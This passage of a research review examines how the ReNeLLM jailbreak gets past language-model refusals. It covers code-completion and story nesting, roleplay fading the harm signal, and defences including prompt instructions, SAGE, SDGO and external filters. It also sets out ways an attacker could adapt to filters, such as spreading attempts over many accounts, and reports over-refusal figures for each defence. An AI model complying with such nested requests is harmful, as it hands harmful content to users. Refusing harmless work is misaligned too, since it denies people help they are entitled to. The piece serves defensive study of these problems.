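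They measured attention again, this time by deleting each token and seeing how much the output changed. They then calculated what fraction of the original harmful request was among the 15 most influential tokens. For Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, the average was 0.16 when the model answered and 0.33 when it judged. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.21 and 0.30.

This fits the 2023 account but adds little support for it. Ding and colleagues left ReNeLLM out of the attention measurement because they needed attacks that keep the request's wording intact. One would also expect harmful words to matter more when the task is to look for harm. The hidden-state plots include ReNeLLM, but the team didn't alter the states to see whether the answers would change.

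Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did make such changes. They studied prompts that surround a harmful request with a role, a scenario and a set of instructions, drawing on several earlier jailbreaks, including ReNeLLM. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and put both in the same surrounding text, so that this text couldn't account for the difference between them.

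Let $r$ be the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless requests without the roleplay, and $\delta$ the same difference with it. Their score,

$$\rho=\frac{\langle\delta,r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2},$$

is close to 1 if the original difference survives and close to 0 if it disappears. In three models' later layers, when roleplay overcame a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request itself but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the answer was about to begin. When the model still refused, the score at that point was 0.26 to 0.30. The models continued to represent the request as harmful, but that information had faded by the time they started to answer.

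In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads with the outputs those heads produced for the same prompt without its scenario. This reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points on requests reserved for testing. The result is much stronger evidence of a cause than the attention scores are. However, the effect may not be specific to harm, because a related edit raised refusals of the harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

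Other jailbreaks seem to work differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal as Llama 3.1 8B processed three kinds of jailbreak. DAN, the role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which hides a request in code, suppressed both, so the model represented the prompt much like a harmless one. PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal. Its prompts still succeeded, so the refusal signal alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

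Chua and colleagues didn't test ReNeLLM, but its code-completion setting resembles CodeAttack, and its story setting is closer to roleplay. If the settings work like the attacks they resemble, code completion may keep a model from detecting the harm as it reads the prompt, while a story may let it detect the harm but weaken the effect on its answer. That would partly explain why training on code completion helped so little with stories.

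The harmfulness signal also returned once the model began to write, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. The refusal signal came back too for DAN and PAIR. By then the model had started to comply, and it usually continued.

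## Which defences worked, and at what cost

A developer can guard a model without retraining it by checking its inputs and outputs or by adding instructions to the prompt. Ding and colleagues tried both approaches in 2023, and later work, some of it theirs, tested stronger versions. A defence with a low attack success rate may still refuse harmless requests (over-refusal) or fail against attackers who know about it.

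### Three safeguards from 2023

Ding and colleagues selected 368 ReNeLLM prompts that had succeeded on every target model, so the success rate started at 100%.

OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that checks a model's answers against 11 categories such as violence and harassment, flagged nothing, so it did not lower the attack's success rate. Ding and colleagues blame a weak underlying model and narrow categories, which mostly concern hate speech and physical harm. Narrow categories can't be the whole explanation, because AdvBench includes 85 requests for hate speech and some of the 368 prompts presumably came from those.

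A perplexity filter cut the attack's success rate only to 95.9%, which means it blocked about 15 prompts. It used GPT-2, a small, old language model, to measure how improbable each stretch of ten tokens was, and blocked any prompt containing a stretch more improbable than anything in AdvBench's plain requests. ReNeLLM's prompts are mostly readable, so the filter blocked few of them. A stricter threshold would block more prompts with misspellings or mixed languages, including those from ordinary users.

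RA-LLM was the most effective defence, reducing ReNeLLM's success rate to 72% with Llama 2 and 76% with Claude 2. It makes five copies of a prompt, deletes a random 30% of the tokens from each, and blocks the prompt if a language model refuses too many of the copies. At the threshold that Ding and colleagues report, one refusal in five should have been enough to block a prompt, so Llama 2 must have answered at least 72% of the damaged copies. Random deletion is suited to stopping attacks that depend on an exact string of tokens, such as GCG. A request to fill in a table, and apparently the harmful request inside it, can still make sense after losing some words. RA-LLM also needs several extra model calls per prompt, and Ding and colleagues consider it too slow for real use.

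### Telling the model to put safety first

A few added sentences worked far better than any of these safeguards. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded under each instruction.

| Instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant | Claude 2 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be useful | 95.9 | 74.7 | 97.8 | 50.3 | 77.4 |
| Be safe and useful | 94.8 | 48.4 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 54.9 |
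| Be safe and useful, safety first | 82.1 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Safety first, with worked examples of scrutiny | 13.9 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Safety first, with a reminder to scrutinize | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every rate in the table matches a whole number of prompts out of 368, so the team probably reused the prompts from the safeguards test. If so, all of them had already succeeded on Claude 2, and telling it to be useful cut the success rate to 50.3%. That instruction shouldn't make a model safer, so many of the prompts had probably only just succeeded, and any change in the surrounding text could make the model refuse. The first row is therefore the fair baseline for the other instructions.

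Asking GPT-4 to be safe as well as useful cut ReNeLLM's success rate from 74.7% to 48.4%, and adding that safety comes first cut it to 4.9%. This supports Ding and colleagues' view that models comply with jailbreak prompts because they put usefulness ahead of safety.

Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 kept complying until it was also instructed to check the prompt for illegal or immoral requests before answering. Worked examples helped less than this added instruction, even though one showed how to refuse a request nested in code completion.

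GPT-3.5's result is also odd, because it had recognized few ReNeLLM prompts as harmful when used as a classifier. The reminder may have helped it find the harm, or it may have made it refuse almost anything in that format. Testing it on harmless tables and code as well would have shown which, but Ding and colleagues report no test of over-refusal for any of the instructions.

They also don't report running ReNeLLM's search against a model that already had the instructions. If each of the search's twenty rounds succeeded 1.6% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

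$$1-(1-0.016)^{20}\approx 0.28.$$

The true figure would probably be lower, since these prompts were unusually strong and the rounds wouldn't be fully independent, but it could still be well above 1.6%.

In a concurrent paper, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) also told the model to rank safety above helpfulness, and they did test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Their prompt gives examples of a harmless question with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal, and asks the model to write brief internal thoughts before its final answer. Across 1,000 combinations of jailbreak and harmful question, none from ReNeLLM, the prompt cut the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 66.4% to 3.6%. The rate rose to 7.8% when the attacker added text telling the model to put the user's question first.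 But Zhang and colleagues tried only four such additions, and an automated search might find better ones.

The defence helped capable models most. It cut the attack's success rate from 57.8% to 35.0% on Vicuna 7B, a small open model, and from 68.2% to 19.2% on the 33-billion-parameter version. It also tended to reduce answer quality more in small models. On 80 ordinary questions, GPT-4 rated Llama 2 7B's answers above those of an older OpenAI model 83.8% of the time without the defence and 63.8% with it. ChatGPT's rate fell only from 96.3% to 87.5%.

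In the SAGE paper, Ding and colleagues later found that goal prioritization lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, from 72% to 61%. GPT-4o mini's score fell by only two points. They suggest that the defence led models to mistake harmless questions for harmful ones, but they don't report how many questions the models refused, so wrong answers could account for some of the drop. The version of the prompt they print also lacks Zhang and colleagues' two examples, and the original might lower scores less.

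Zhang and colleagues also built the ranking into training. They paired each harmful request with two instructions, one that put safety first and one that put helpfulness first, and trained the model to refuse under the first and comply under the second. They reasoned that a model trained only with the safety instruction could learn to ignore it. On Llama 2 13B, jailbreaks succeeded 6.6% of the time after this training, compared with 20.3% after ordinary safety fine-tuning. With no jailbreaks in the training data, the figures were 34.0% and 56.8%. General performance barely changed, but the method teaches the model to give harmful answers when told to put helpfulness first, so the developer has to keep users from giving that instruction.

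### Making the model act on its own judgement

SAGE addresses the discrimination-generation gap more directly, by having the model judge each request and tie its answer to the verdict. It puts fixed instructions before every request. The model checks the content for open or hidden harm, then breaks the task into parts and looks for a harmful request inside a harmless-looking one. If it finds any harm, it must refuse and explain why. Otherwise it should help. It doesn't have to write out the analysis, which saves time.

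SAGE cut ReNeLLM's success rate, as measured by the refusal-keyword check, to 2% or less on all seven models that Ding and colleagues tested. These included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on which nearly every attack had succeeded without SAGE. Both halves of SAGE's instructions mattered. On Gemma 2 9B, the success rate was 76% without the checks and 88% with the checks but without the rules on how to respond. GPT-4o rated the answers in the second case as less harmful (2.9 out of 5, against 3.6 in the first), so checking for harm had some effect, but Gemma didn't reliably refuse without an explicit instruction to do so.

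SAGE barely lowered scores on general benchmarks. Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score fell from 72% to 71%, and its average answer-quality score fell from 4.58 to 4.39 out of 5. These are weak tests of over-refusal, because few exam questions sound dangerous. The team also tried two rewordings of SAGE, which worked about equally well. This suggests that the defence doesn't depend on its exact wording, but not that it would withstand a reworded attack. SAGE's second check is close to a description of scenario nesting, so the defence may work less well against other kinds of disguise.

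SDGO moves the idea into training, so the model needs no extra instructions in use. The model answers a request, then judges whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the answer was appropriate. Ding and colleagues set the rewards as follows:

| Model's verdict on the request | Model's verdict on the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
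| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

If the answer is safe but inappropriate, the reward changes sign, so refusing a harmless request earns −0.5.

These values favour caution. Suppose the model will judge a request harmful with probability $p$, and would also judge a full answer to such a request harmful. The expected value of refusing is then $p-0.5(1-p)$, and the expected value of answering is $-p+0.5(1-p)$. Refusing is better whenever $p$ is above one third.

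The training algorithm weakens this lean. It samples eight answers to each prompt and compares each reward $s_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the eight:

$$\tilde{A}_i=\frac{s_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive score more likely. If the model gives the same verdict on the request all eight times, dividing by $\sigma$ removes the difference in size between rewards of 1 and 0.5.

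SDGO needs no human labels or second model because the model acts as its own judge, but a model with poor judgement would learn from its own mistakes. The next table compares SDGO with three other defences. One is a reminder to be responsible, placed before and after the request. Another is a single example of a refusal. The third is plain fine-tuning, for which the team trained the models on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the same training prompts. Over-refusal is the share of requests a model refuses on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

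| Defence | ReNeLLM success, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | ReNeLLM success, Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Over-refusal, Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6 | 93 | 2 |
| Reminder | 6 | 26 | 74 | 4 |
| Example of a refusal | 1 | 18 | 70 | 3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 4 | 12 | 8 | 17 |
| SDGO | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The example of a refusal worked well against attacks on Llama, but it tripled over-refusal and cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 88% to 33%. SDGO left that score about where it was, at 90%, and has the best balance of safety and usefulness in the table.

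SDGO's training data included ReNeLLM prompts, so the zeros show only that the models learned to refuse a familiar attack on new requests. The only unfamiliar attacks in the evaluation were PAIR and GPTFuzzer (a set of jailbreak templates), with 50 prompts each. On Qwen, PAIR succeeded 32% of the time without a defence, 10% after plain fine-tuning and 4% after SDGO. GPTFuzzer's success rate fell from 20% to zero with either kind of training. The difference between 10% and 4% on PAIR is three prompts, which is too few to conclude that SDGO generalizes better than plain fine-tuning.

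A third approach changes the model's internal state to make it more cautious. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guard*, measured how a safety reminder shifts a model's average hidden state on harmful requests, then added a multiple of that shift while the model reasoned. On Qwen3 4B, PAIR's success rate fell from 53% to 7% with the reminder alone and to 3% with both. The model's XSTest score, where 1 is best, rose from 0.861 with no defence to 0.925 with the reminder, then fell slightly to 0.893 when the shift was added.

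### Filters outside the model

A safety filter can check the prompt before it reaches the model, the answer before it reaches the user, or both. Xin and colleagues ran six filters on ReNeLLM prompts for GPT-4o and on the model's answers, and counted a sample as missed if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured false alarms on 417 harmless requests that matched the harmful ones in topic.

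| Filter | ReNeLLM samples missed (%) | False alarms (%) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 39 | 5 | 0.46 |
| LlamaGuard | 3 | 6 | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 0 | 100 | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 5 | 6 | 0.03 |
| GradSafe (prompts only) | 97 | 12 | 40.67 |
| o3 | 1 | 14 | 7.22 |

LlamaGuard, a Meta model fine-tuned to classify harmful text, offers the best combination of detection, false alarms, speed and cost. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 missed slightly fewer harmful prompts, but it took over seven seconds and cost about a cent per sample, and it raised more than twice as many false alarms. PromptGuard's perfect detection is worthless because it also flagged every harmless request. InjecGuard caught only 47% of plain harmful requests, which suggests it reacted more to the form of the ReNeLLM prompts than to their content. It might therefore also block harmless tables and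 code.

Some of the samples that a filter missed may have been harmless refusals, so the true share of successful attacks could be lower. The 3% for LlamaGuard is also uncertain because the same figures appear in the results for a different attack on GPT-4o, probably through a copying error. But LlamaGuard missed only 6% of ReNeLLM samples on Llama 3.1 8B, so 3% is plausible.

The false-alarm rates are probably higher than most users would see, because Xin and colleagues chose harmless requests close to sensitive subjects, such as the history of bomb technology. But these requests were plainly worded, so the rates don't measure how often a filter would block a programmer's request for help with unfinished code.

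ReNeLLM could adapt to a filter without redesign, because an attacker could run it against the whole filtered system and count a blocked prompt as another failed round. Filtering the answers is probably harder to get around than filtering the prompts, since rewording a request doesn't disguise what the model writes in response.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, came closer to testing this by allowing each attack as many queries against a defended model as against an undefended one, up to 80 per request for ReNeLLM. Without added defences, ReNeLLM succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o and 12% to Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating the plain request 80 times succeeded on 11% and 9% respectively, so rewriting and nesting added only 3 percentage points on Claude.

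Luo and Han then combined defences. Their most protective combination puts two filters before the model and three after it, and adds a safety reminder to the prompt. Across five attacks, including ReNeLLM, it cut the success rate to zero on GPT-5.4 mini and by an average of 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. However, it also raised the refusal rate for XSTest's harmless requests from zero to about 8%, and added about two seconds per response in a test on Llama 3 8B.

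A lighter pair of prompt filters, PromptGuard and WildGuard, reduced attack success by 90.4% on GPT-5.4 mini and 84.8% on Gemini, and refused only 1.2% of the harmless requests. Luo and Han presumably used a later version of PromptGuard than the one that flagged everything. The lighter pair looks like the better choice for services where an occasional harmful answer is tolerable.

Repeated attempts are still a limited form of adaptation. Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their strength against undefended models, and acknowledge that this may have left out attacks that target a particular defence.

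Luo and Han also left out the strongest commercial models, because attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs. They credit the developers' own safety mechanisms, but their results can't separate the effect of filters from that of training. One mechanism they cite is Anthropic's practice, described on a 2026 help page, of applying stronger filters to accounts that repeatedly violate its policies. This could hamper ReNeLLM in particular, since its search relies on repeated attempts, although an attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts.
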